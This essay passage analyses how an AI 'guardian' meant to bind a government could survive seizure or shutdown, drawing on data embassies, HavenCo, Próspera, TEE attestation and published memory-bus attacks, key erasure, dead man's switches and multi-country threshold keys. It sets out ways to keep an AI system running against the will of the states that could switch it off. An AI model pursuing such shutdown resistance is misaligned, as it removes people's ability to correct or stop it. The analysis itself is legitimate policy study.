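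The risk also changes a great deal over time. In the data that Jensen and colleagues used, governments carried out about 42 expropriations a year in the 1970s and fewer than two a year in the 1980s. Anyone who judged the risk from a quiet decade would badly underestimate it. A guardian that faced a 0.1% risk of seizure every year would have an 82% chance of surviving 200 years. If the risk rose to 5% a year for one of those decades, that chance would fall to about 50%.

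### What the test leaves out

The rule assumes that governments estimate p, B and C correctly. A minister who thinks the chance of success is 0.6 when it is really 0.4 will go ahead, and the government will lose 300 on average. That expected loss doesn't protect the residents, because the attempt still succeeds four times in ten. Over 200 years, with an election every four years, 50 governments would make their own estimates. If each had a 2% chance of seizing the guardian through such a misjudgment, the guardian would have only a 36% chance of outlasting all 50.

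Some governments seize property for ideological reasons that the calculation leaves out. Fidel Castro promised in 1960 to "take and take" from foreign companies, and Cuba lost most of its trade with the United States as a result. A movement that believed no machine should overrule an elected parliament might accept a similar loss. But Kobrin found that only a small minority of the countries that seized foreign firms after 1960 did so on a mass scale for ideological reasons. The others usually picked particular firms or industries, which suggests they were weighing gains against losses.

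The effect of a regime change is less clear. Mass seizures followed revolution in Cuba and independence in Angola, but Minor repeated an older study that linked expropriation to political instability in general and found reason to doubt the link. The risk may depend on who takes over. Between 1960 and 1985, more than 300 governments held power in 79 developing countries, and 28 of them carried out 62% of the expropriations. A guardian could therefore be fairly safe under most governments but in great danger under a few, which its designers can't identify in advance.

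The guardian's designers can at least avoid giving a new government a good excuse for seizure. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* covers seizures from 1990 to 2014 and reports that, in countries with a reputation for serious corruption, stronger legal protection for foreign investors was associated with more expropriation. The paper's explanation is that the public suspects earlier officials of taking bribes to grant good terms, and so supports breaking those terms. If the designers got their site through a secret deal with unusually generous terms, the next government could present a seizure as a fight against corruption.

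## Can a treaty keep the host state out?

Police could force their way into almost any foreign embassy within minutes, but they very rarely do. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty that nearly every state has joined, makes embassies *inviolable*, which means the host state's officials may not enter one without the head of mission's consent, and may not search it or take anything from it. If a guardian's data centre had the same status, the host would break international law by seizing it.

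But the convention doesn't cover data centres. Alejandro Escobar, Joyce Adetutu and Stuart Blythe of the law firm Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, point out that it protects only traditional diplomatic missions and that relying on it for servers would be risky. A state that wants this protection for its data has to negotiate a separate treaty. Servers that one state keeps in another under such a treaty are called a *data embassy*.

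### The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement

Estonia set up the first data embassy. Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, traces the country's interest in the idea to a wave of cyberattacks in 2007 that knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Ten years later, Estonia signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, under which it rents a dedicated space in a Luxembourg data centre.

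Article 3 makes the space inviolable and exempt from "search, requisition, attachment or execution". (The last two are ways for a court to take property, usually to pay a debt.) No Luxembourg official may enter without approval from a representative whom Estonia appoints. In a fire or another dangerous emergency, Luxembourg may presume this approval, so a host that badly wanted to get in could falsely claim an emergency. The Vienna Convention has no such exception for embassies.

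Under Article 4, Luxembourg must protect the space against intrusion and damage as well as it protects itself. That would help against burglars or a mob, but less against a foreign military, since Luxembourg's army has only about a thousand soldiers.

Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment immunity from every form of legal process, so no court can order its seizure. Article 6 treats the stored data as Estonian state archives, allows Estonia to use any encryption, and forbids Luxembourg from censoring or restricting the site's communications. A guardian would need protection for its communications as much as inviolability, because a host can disable the guardian by cutting its fibre connection.

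The agreement binds only Luxembourg. It would not stop the United States from sending the operator an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline, or a chip supplier from refusing to sell spare parts. The text also defines the protected systems as assets "stored" on Estonia's equipment, and Article 7 forbids any use incompatible with the agreement's purpose. If a guardian in the same space started blocking a foreign government's payments, Luxembourg could argue that it never agreed to host this, so a guardian would need a treaty written for a live service.

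If Luxembourg broke the agreement, Estonia could go to arbitration under Article 8. Each state appoints one arbitrator within two months, and those two choose a third. If the panel is still incomplete after three months, either state can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the missing appointments. The panel has no deadline, so a guardian could be off for the whole arbitration. The decision is final and binding, but the panel has no means of enforcing it.

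Article 10 is the most serious problem for a permanent commitment because it lets either state end the agreement with 24 months' written notice, without giving a reason. Luxembourg must then hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's representative. Two years is plenty of time to move a backup elsewhere, but parliamentary terms last four years, so a government that wanted the guardian gone could give notice soon after an election and be free of it before the next one. Because it would have broken no promise, other countries would have little reason to retaliate, and the expected penalty in the seizure test would be small.

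### The guest can still walk in

The agreement keeps Luxembourg out of the servers, but Estonia has full control over them. Estonia appoints the representative who controls entry, and it holds the encryption keys.

Suppose the country in the dividend example puts its guardian in Luxembourg on the same terms. A new government that wants to halve the dividend appoints a new representative, who flies to Luxembourg and switches the servers off. Luxembourg has to let this person in. If residents asked a Luxembourg court to keep the guardian running, they would probably fail, because the equipment is immune from legal process. They might do better if the guardian were in an ordinary rented data centre, where a judge could at least order the landlord to leave the machines on until the case ended.

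The designers could ask a foreign state to be the guest instead.

| Guest state | Host state | Who controls entry | How the bound state could stop the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bound state | A foreign state | The bound state | Send its own representative to switch it off |
| A foreign state | The bound state | The foreign guest | Give 24 months' notice, or break the treaty |
| A foreign state | Another foreign state | The foreign guest | Persuade or pay either of them |

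Having a foreign state as the guest makes a sudden shutdown harder, but that state would hold the keys to another country's fund and could take control of the guardian without breaking in. The two governments could also agree to amend the treaty at any time without asking the guardian or the residents.

A guardian with no state behind it would have little to bargain with. States respect each other's embassies partly because each has diplomats in the other's capital, so a government that raids an embassy puts its own diplomats at risk. The guardian would have no territory on which to host an embassy in return. It could offer rent or useful services, which would protect it for as long as the host wanted them.

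### The revival of 2026

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, but the idea remained a niche one until governments began to worry about where their AI would run. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes data embassies, which mainly store backups, from *digital embassies*, which can also run live services. It divides these arrangements into four tiers:

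1. backing up critical data
2. running essential systems from abroad
3. keeping public services going when the government at home can't
4. using foreign computing power or AI that a state can't build for itself

Only the backup tier is fairly well established. A guardian would need the less tested tiers because it would be a live service running on scarce AI hardware. For the fourth tier, the institute warns that the host's legal guarantees may not cover embargoes or decisions by technology companies. It also says that it is uncertain how credible legal guarantees are under pressure, and that when a hosted system goes down, it may be hard to tell whether the cause is political or technical.

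The institute advises guest governments never to give up control of their keys, access, or the core rules for decisions. That makes sense for a government that wants to protect its own records, but a guardian meant to bind that government would need it to give up this control.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, offers countries a framework for negotiating digital embassies. It lists five areas in which they need to build trust: political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. Some of its proposals would suit a guardian, such as regular drills in moving the work to another site and encryption in which intermediaries hold no keys. On political commitment, it calls for decisions that "outlast political cycles" and suggests multi-year initiatives as one way to signal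 this, but a dividend that must last for centuries needs more than that.

Some would-be hosts have turned to domestic law. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign states apply their own laws to designated cloud systems on its territory. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, from April 2025, would create three kinds of site. A private hub would operate only under the guest country's law. In an extended hub, an operator or its customers could run their work under that law, and a virtual hub would allow the same for foreign work in a shared environment. India has been exploring a data embassy arrangement with the United Arab Emirates. A general law can be quicker to use than a new treaty, but the host can repeal it on its own.

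Nighat thinks that data embassies risk being "all form, no substance". Estonia's relied on technology from Microsoft, Dell EMC and Ericsson, and Saudi Arabia's plans depend on Nvidia, Google and Oracle. This criticism seems too harsh for Estonia, because a backup in Luxembourg would survive an invasion of Estonia whoever made the equipment. It applies more strongly to a guardian, which needs working chips every day and new ones every few years. Nighat also describes a data embassy as a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control, but legal jurisdiction has already failed to protect some guests from their hosts.

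### HavenCo and its landlord

*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes how a group of American entrepreneurs tried in 2000 to put servers beyond the reach of every government. Their company, HavenCo, set up on Sealand, a Second World War anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it a principality. Britain and the United States did not recognise it as a state.

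The founders planned for attacks from outside with armed guards, backup satellite links, and the destruction of the servers if invaders got in. They worried much less about the Bates family. In their business plan, they listed breach of contract as the only risk from the family and considered it unlikely, because "once we will have taken occupation of his island, we will control Sealand".

No foreign government invaded. HavenCo attracted only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites, and could not afford the large payments it had promised Sealand. The family began to interfere in the business. In May 2002 it turned down a video-streaming customer, fearing that the United States would push Britain to pressure Sealand. That November Sealand offered to take over the company and deal with its debts, and Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, handed over administrative access to the servers.

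According to Lackey, Bates's son Michael broke the deal within days, shut Lackey out and kept his personal computers. Lackey said Sealand owed him $220,000 and called HavenCo "effectively 'nationalized'". Michael Bates disputes this account and says that he also put a lot of work into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. HavenCo, by then under the family's control, announced that Lackey had no valid visa to return.

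Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law. It depended on Sealand's laws to protect it from Sealand, which had no institutions that could restrain the ruling family. And because HavenCo had rejected other countries' authority over the platform, it was in a poor position to ask them for help. Even a tiny host state that seems too weak to threaten anyone could capture a guardian once it had the passwords. The video-streaming case suggests that such a host might also give in to a larger state before that state had made a threat.

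### Honduras and Próspera

Honduras used its courts, its constitution and international treaties to make its promise. In 2013 it amended the constitution to allow special zones, called ZEDEs, with their own regulations and low taxes. The American company Honduras Próspera established one on the Caribbean island of Roatán.

Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the investors' main written argument in their case against the state, describes several protections for investors. If Honduras repealed the zone law, they would keep their rights for at least ten years. The law also gave them any better terms Honduras granted in other treaties, and a treaty with Kuwait guaranteed the rules for 50 years. In 2021 the company signed a stability contract with the state. Honduras argues that the zone was never lawfully established.

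Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the zone law and began to remove the zones from the constitution, but never completed the amendment. The Supreme Court, which had earlier upheld the system, ruled in 2024 that it had been unconstitutional from the start. The investors say Castro's government had packed the court. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) reported in September that the zones were still legally void, although a more business-friendly president, Nasry Asfura, had taken office in January.

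The investors took their case to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank group. They initially claimed close to $10.8 billion, according to Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024). Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but the case went on. In February 2025 the tribunal rejected an objection from Honduras, so the investors did not have to go through the Honduran courts first, according to Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025). In their memorial, filed in October 2025, the investors ask the tribunal to restore the company's rights or award $1.63 billion.

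Honduras then asked for a decision on several objections to the tribunal's jurisdiction before the rest of the case was heard. The tribunal refused in March 2026 (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 6*), partly because the case had already lasted three years. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 5* (2025) reserves 20–28 September 2027 for the hearing, more than five years after the repeal. Asfura has meanwhile brought Honduras back into ICSID to reassure investors. *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026) dates the renewed membership to 16 August.

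Breaking the promise may therefore be expensive, but Castro left office before any payment was due. Even the full $1.63 billion would be less than the government in the dividend example saves in a month by halving the dividend.

Próspera is still on Roatán. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) reported in June that Próspera was strengthening its hold there despite the court rulings. El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026) reported that Honduras's attorney general filed a complaint in September against two people linked to Próspera, and that Próspera responded by asking for talks. A property developer can operate for a while with its buildings and a disputed legal status. A guardian in that position might keep its servers, but banks would have no duty to follow its orders.

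### The raid on Mexico's embassy

Governments occasionally break the rule on embassies too. On the night of 5 April 2024, Ecuadorian police forced their way into Mexico's embassy in Quito and took away Jorge Glas, a former vice-president of Ecuador who had been convicted of corruption twice. Glas had been sheltering there since December, and Mexico had granted him asylum hours earlier.

Mexico broke off diplomatic relations and sued Ecuador at the International Court of Justice, and governments across Latin America condemned the raid. In May the court declined to order emergency measures because Ecuador had promised to protect the embassy building and its contents. Glas remained in prison, and Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, won re-election the following year.

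Noboa argued that Mexico had abused its immunity by protecting a convicted criminal. A government could say much the same about a guardian if the country's courts had ruled that the guardian was unlawfully obstructing parliament. The police needed to enter the embassy only once to get what Noboa wanted, and a single entry to a data centre could likewise disable a guardian for long enough to replace it. A later promise to respect the building would not restore the full dividend.

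### Why hosts tolerate the Red Cross

An organisation without territory or weapons can get much the same legal protection as an embassy, and hosts usually respect it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, based in Geneva, has agreements with about a hundred governments that typically make its offices and archives inviolable, and it works on both sides of many wars.

They have practical reasons to. The Red Cross visits prisoners of war and carries messages to their families, so a government that expels it may lose news of its own captured soldiers. Its staff normally report on conditions in a prison only to the authorities who run it, and in 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that they could not be made to testify. If a government refuses to let its staff into a prison, the Red Cross can try to persuade it and, in rare cases, criticise it publicly. A host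 would gain very little by seizing its offices.

Governments can also stop cooperating. Israel halted Red Cross visits to Palestinian detainees in October 2023, and that December the organisation closed its office in Nicaragua at the government's request. The agreements also do not keep out hackers, who in November 2021 broke into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people whom the Red Cross and its partners were helping.

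A guardian could copy some of this by doing useful work for a foreign host, keeping the host's secrets and staying out of its politics. But the bound state would still have a reason to attack it, because the guardian's job is to stop that state's government from doing something it wants to do. A guardian that relied on persuasion, as the Red Cross does, would be much safer, but if the dividend were halved, it could only send a confidential letter of complaint.

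## Can encryption make seized hardware useless?

Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg lets Estonia encrypt everything on its servers there. If Luxembourg broke the agreement and seized them, it would have the machines but couldn't read the data. A guardian's designers could use the same protection. It would hinder a host state that wanted to use the guardian, but not one that wanted to shut it down, since that doesn't require reading any data.

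### Stored data and working data

Encryption scrambles data so that, in practice, nobody can unscramble it without the key, which is a long random number. The most common method, AES, allows 256-bit keys, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years, on average, to find the right one. Police who copied a guardian's encrypted drives could not read them without the key, but they could keep the copy, and over two centuries somebody might discover a flaw in the method.

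Businesses and cloud companies universally encrypt stored data, according to Intel (2022). Data that a processor is working on usually isn't encrypted, because a chip can't do ordinary arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A guardian therefore has to decrypt its weights when it starts, and they stay readable in memory for as long as it runs. The decryption key is often in memory too.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but it typically makes the work thousands of times slower. Even if the work were only a thousand times slower, the small guardian would need 104,000 servers instead of 104, and about 1,500 megawatts of power. Its payment orders would also come out encrypted, so somebody would still need a key to decrypt them before a bank could read them.

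The guardian needs its key again after every restart. If the key is stored on site, police can take it along with the drives, and if an administrator types it in, police can threaten the administrator. A better plan is to keep the key in another country and send it only to a machine that can prove it is running the guardian's unaltered software.

### How a chip proves what it is running

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor and its memory that the rest of the computer can't read, even on its owner's orders. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how the chipmaker AMD does this for a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind that cloud companies rent out. A separate processor on the chip creates a random key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the other software. The chip encrypts data when writing it to memory and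 decrypts it when reading it back. If the cloud company's administrators look at the memory, they see scrambled data, and if they tamper with it, the chip detects the change.

The proof is called *remote attestation*. For a guardian, it would work like this:

1. As the software loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a secret that the factory built into it.
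3. The foreign key-holder checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
4. If both are right, the key-holder sends the key.

If the host had changed the guardian to approve half payments, the fingerprint would be wrong and the key would never arrive. But attestation can't show that the original software was any good. Asad and colleagues point out that a chip will correctly report the fingerprint of a program with a hidden back door.

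The scheme also depends on trusting AMD. Intel and NVIDIA sell similar protection, but they are also American companies. If the US government ordered one of the three to certify a fake machine, a key-holder in any country could mistake it for a real one. The government could also order the company to withhold certificates for new chips, so that the guardian could never replace its old chips.

### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

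In autumn 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks showing that anyone who can open the server can defeat these protections with cheap equipment. All three use a small device attached to the server's memory.

| Attack | Protections it defeated | Server memory | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | About $1,000 |
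| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and attestation for NVIDIA GPUs | DDR5, the successor to DDR4 | Under $1,000 |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the most damaging attack. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts, whereas an earlier study had used equipment costing about $170,000. They extracted the secret keys behind Intel's attestation and could then sign valid reports for software running without any protection. They also broke into Secret, a blockchain network whose servers all share one master key, by attacking a single server. A guardian with the same key at every site would have the same weakness. A host state could also use a forged report to trick a foreign key-holder into sending it the key.

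Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised their products would stop physical attacks. Intel restated that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). After WireTap, it advised running servers in physically secure places, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD ruled out a fix for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

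The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these products should resist. The makers did publish the limits of their guarantees, but Chuang and colleagues found that many customers use the technology because they don't want to trust whoever runs the servers. A guardian would be in the same position as those customers. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that helped develop the Battering RAM attack, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server, and says the attack leaves no trace. A host state might therefore capture a guardian during a routine repair.

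The weakness is in how the chips encrypt memory, and Intel has said it can't change this on existing processors. Its older PC version resisted such attacks but covered only 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte but encrypts it more weakly. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considered waiting for better hardware unrealistic and proposed a stopgap. An organisation that guards its data centres well would issue a certificate for each of its chips, so a remote user could check who holds the machine. The organisation could also cancel a certificate, for instance after a raid. But Sakurai assumes that attackers can't access the organisation's own machines, and a host state could.

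Some attacks found in 2026 don't require opening the server. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed that a malicious cloud company could use software alone to read and change an AMD-protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation from an older generation of AMD server chips. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update, as AMD did for one called StackWarp, according to SecurityWeek. A guardian would need such updates for as long as it ran.

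### Warheads without codes

Governments have long worried that someone could seize a powerful device that only its owner should be able to use. In 1960, members of a US congressional committee visited NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than one American sentry to stop the allies from using them. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons, called permissive action links, which keep a warhead from working until someone enters a code. Later versions shut down after too many wrong attempts, and guards could destroy the internal parts of some weapons without causing an explosion. The United States still relies on such locks for its bombs abroad, including those in Turkey.

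The people responsible for a weapon may resent a lock that could stop it from working in an emergency. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. A guardian's operators would face similar pressure to keep a spare key somewhere convenient.

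The largest case of a state holding nuclear weapons without the codes to use them began when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads left in Ukraine, along with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles for bombers and about 2,600 tactical weapons. It was the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, but Ukraine could not fire it. Russia's president and the commander of the joint forces held launch authority, and the control cables ran to Moscow.

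Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to take control of the weapons differ, partly because they measure different things. TIME reported that Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the codes in six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who thought full operational control would take 12 to 18 months. The Kyiv Independent mentions a 1990s estimate of five to seven years, but for restoring the country's nuclear potential, which sounds like a much larger job. Nobody tested these estimates, and the Russian officers had a motive to make Ukraine look dangerous, since Moscow wanted the weapons back.

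In *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), an interview in Arms Control Today, Budjeryn said Ukraine could technically have taken control of the weapons "with some effort". But the missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which made them poorly suited to deterring Russia next door, and keeping them would have isolated Ukraine. According to a document in the National Security Archive, the guaranteed service life of some warheads began to run out in 1993, and Ukraine couldn't maintain them. Ukraine gave the weapons up in return for reactor fuel and security assurances, and the last warheads left in 1996.

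The codes kept Ukraine from firing the weapons for a time, and two great powers used that time to press it to disarm. Encryption that protected a seized guardian for a year would help little if nobody used the year to get the guardian back. Ukraine also got something in return for weapons it couldn't fire, because nobody could remove them without its cooperation. A host state holding a guardian it couldn't use could likewise demand something for returning it.

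### Hardware that erases its keys

A designer who fears that the host will eventually break in can have the hardware destroy its keys before the host can get them. Banks already use devices that do this, called hardware security modules, to store keys and approve transactions. The highest of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for such devices, requires a module to detect a break-in from any direction and erase its keys at once. Batteries keep the sensors working during a power cut.

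A module protects only what is inside it, but the guardian's weights and working keys would also be in its servers' memory. The alarm would therefore have to cover the servers too, and cut their power when triggered. Many repairs would then require somebody to disarm the alarm, and police could threaten that person. At the failure rate in the cluster that Lablup studied, the small guardian's 104 servers would need about 77 repairs a year, not counting simple restarts.

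False alarms are a bigger problem for a system that must last for centuries. Suppose the only copy of the keys is in one module, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty sensor or dead battery erases it. The keys would probably not last 200 years. Losing them this way would be almost four times as likely as seizure, at the yearly rate Kobrin's figures suggest.

If the fund had a dead man's switch, a false alarm could also trigger it, and the payout would leave nothing for later dividends. A backup key would prevent this but would give the state something else to seek, unless the designers split the key among several sites.

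### What the state can still do

Asad and colleagues write of AMD's technology that availability "cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch". Better chips wouldn't change this, because even a perfectly secure computer needs electricity.

By the seizure test, encryption can deter a government that needs the guardian's keys, but not one that only needs to switch the guardian off. Suppose the government wants a fund worth 2,000 units that only the guardian's keys can move, and the attempt would cost it 1,100. If encryption and key erasure cut its chance of getting the keys to 10%, the expected gain is 200, so the attempt isn't worth making. If the government instead wants to halve a dividend paid out of yearly taxes, the gain is also worth 2,000, but it only has to switch the guardian off. Encryption doesn't prevent that, so the chance of success stays close to 1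 and the expected gain close to 2,000.

Key erasure can even help such a government. When Truman lost the steel case, he could return the mills in working order. A court could also make a government return the guardian's servers, but if the alarm had erased the only keys, the guardian would not start again. A government that knew this could send police to set off the alarm.

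## Does running copies in several countries help?

A state can switch off only the machines it can reach. If the guardian also ran in six other countries, a government that cut the power at one site would not stop the dividend. The weights are easy to copy, and running seven sites would cost little compared with the dividend payments. But each site also gives another government a chance to take control of the guardian, so the designers have to decide how much any one site can do alone.

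### How many sites must agree

Suppose the guardian runs at n sites, each in a different country, and the banks that hold its fund accept an order only if at least k sites have signed it. The number k is the *threshold*.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this. For a threshold of two, the key is the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each site stores one other point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and reveal the key, but a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so one point reveals nothing about the key. A threshold of four uses a curve that takes four points to determine. Later methods let the sites sign an order together without putting the whole key in one place, where police could take it.

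If the guardian runs at n sites and needs k of them to act, hosts can capture it by seizing k sites or disable it by seizing n − k + 1, which leaves fewer than k working. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k makes capture harder but disabling easier. With fully independent copies, k is 1. All the hosts would have to shut down their copies to disable the guardian, but any one host could capture it and empty the fund.

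Say there are seven sites, each with a 10% chance of seizure per decade, and the hosts decide independently. There are 35 ways to pick four sites out of seven, so the chance of exactly four seizures is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.26%. Adding the chances of five, six and seven seizures brings it to 0.27%. The same method gives the rest of this table:

| Threshold k | Seizures needed for capture | Chance of capture per decade | Seizures needed for disablement | Chance of disablement per decade |
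|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 52% | 7 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 2 | 15% | 6 | 0.0006% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6% | 5 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 4 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.02% | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0006% | 2 | 15% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.00001% | 1 | 52% |

If yearly taxes fund the dividend, the main danger is that the guardian will be disabled, so a threshold of three looks better than four. If the guardian has a large fund, capture is the greater danger, so its designers might prefer four or five. But with a threshold of five, three hosts could disable the guardian and trigger the fund's dead man's switch.

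The figures in the table apply if a host that seizes a site can always use that site's share of the key. If encryption prevented this in half of seizures, the chance of capture with a threshold of three would fall from 2.6% to about 0.4%, while the chance of disablement would stay at 0.02%. Encryption therefore complements copies abroad by making a low threshold safer.

Over longer periods, the guardian's survival depends on replacing lost sites. With a threshold of four and every lost site replaced before the next decade begins, it would have a 95% chance of lasting 200 years, compared with 12% for a single site. If nobody replaced the lost sites, the chance would be about 0.6%, worse than with a single site, because four sites would have to survive and each would have an 88% chance of being seized by then. So somebody must have the authority to choose new hosts and give them shares of the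 key, and a government could put pressure on that person too.

Each site also has to check the payments itself before it signs. The small guardian would therefore need 104 servers in each country, or 728 in all. They would draw about 10.5 megawatts and cost $364 million at $500,000 a server.

### When the hosts act together

The assumption that hosts decide independently is doing most of the work in these figures. Suppose there is also a 2% chance per decade that all seven hosts seize their sites together. With a threshold of four, the chance of failure becomes

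0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.023

or about 2.3%, more than eight times what it was. The chance of lasting 200 years falls from 95% to 63%.

The chance that the hosts act together matters more than the number of sites. No threshold protects against all seven hosts seizing their sites at once, and adding sites barely helps. With 21 sites and a threshold of 11, the chance of failure per decade would still be 2.0%. Keeping the original seven sites but halving the chance of joint action would cut it to 1.3%.

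Running copies in several countries also affects how easily the bound state could pay the hosts to stop the guardian. In the earlier example, stopping it was worth 2,000 units to the bound state and cost a single host 1,100 (600 in lost services and 500 in retaliation). If seven hosts shared the services equally, each would lose about 86 in services and still face 500 in retaliation. Paying four of them would take at least 2,343, which is more than the bound state would gain, so it wouldn't pay. But if the only countries that might retaliate were the hosts, and they all agreed not to, the price would drop to about 343.

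Governments can quickly agree to block access to assets held in several countries. By February 2022 Russia's central bank had spread its foreign reserves over several countries and cut its holdings of dollars. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan froze the reserves within their reach, and neutral Switzerland joined them. Russia lost the use of about $300 billion, roughly half of its reserves. It kept its gold, which was in Russia, and its Chinese yuan.

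This suggests choosing hosts that are rivals. A guardian with sites in the United States, China and a few countries close to neither would be hard to shut down by agreement. But such governments probably wouldn't agree to host it together, since each might suspect the others of planning to capture it.

### One operator in many countries

Hosting copies in seven countries may offer little protection if the same company runs all seven data centres, because international law lets a state claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory. To find where this might matter, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and recorded each operator's nationality.

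| Share of projects outside the US | American operators | Chinese operators |
|---|---|---|
| By number | 18% | 8% |
| By investment | 48% | 5% |
| By investment, AI projects only | 56% | 0% |

Richardson and colleagues call this an initial estimate. Their data ends in 2024, lacks a named operator for 36% of the investment, and probably undercounts Chinese companies. Even so, local operators accounted for only 11% of the investment, so a designer who wanted a different local company at every site would have limited choice.

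The best-known American law of this kind is the CLOUD Act of March 2018. It lets US authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data is stored abroad, as ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* explains. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Microsoft France about the law. A senator asked Anton Carniaux, the company's legal director, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, but he could not. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft can’t protect French data from US government access*, Microsoft also said no European company had been affected in recent years.

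The CLOUD Act concerns access to data, so the main danger it poses to a guardian is capture, unless encryption keeps the operator from reading the weights and keys. If one American company ran four of the seven sites, a single order like the one that took Fable 5 offline might also disable the guardian.

### Where the chips are

AI chips are even more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI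 Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips.

A small guardian could still find seven host countries. It needs 832 GPUs at each site, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites Oxford research that found data centres suitable for advanced AI in 32 countries. The guardian with 10,000 servers would need 80,000 GPUs in each country, which far fewer countries could supply.

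Replacement chips are a harder problem because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A war over Taiwan, or an American ban on sales to the guardian, would cut off all seven sites at once. A threshold would not help, because the chips at every site would be wearing out at the same time. Chinese chips are a possible but small second source. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

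President Trump wants even more of the machines to be in the United States. On 20 November 2026 he said that American companies building data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise take all of them, and said his administration would stop a planned site in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate or date and said he hadn't yet told his officials. If the tax became law, a guardian would have fewer foreign sites to choose from. But companies from other countries might build some of the missing sites, and American orders would be harder to enforce there.

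### How Bitcoin survived China's ban

Bitcoin is the largest test so far of what happens when a major host country expels a network of machines. Its "miners" are specialised computers that compete, by guessing, to add the next batch of payments to a shared record. Their combined speed is called the hashrate, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses a second.

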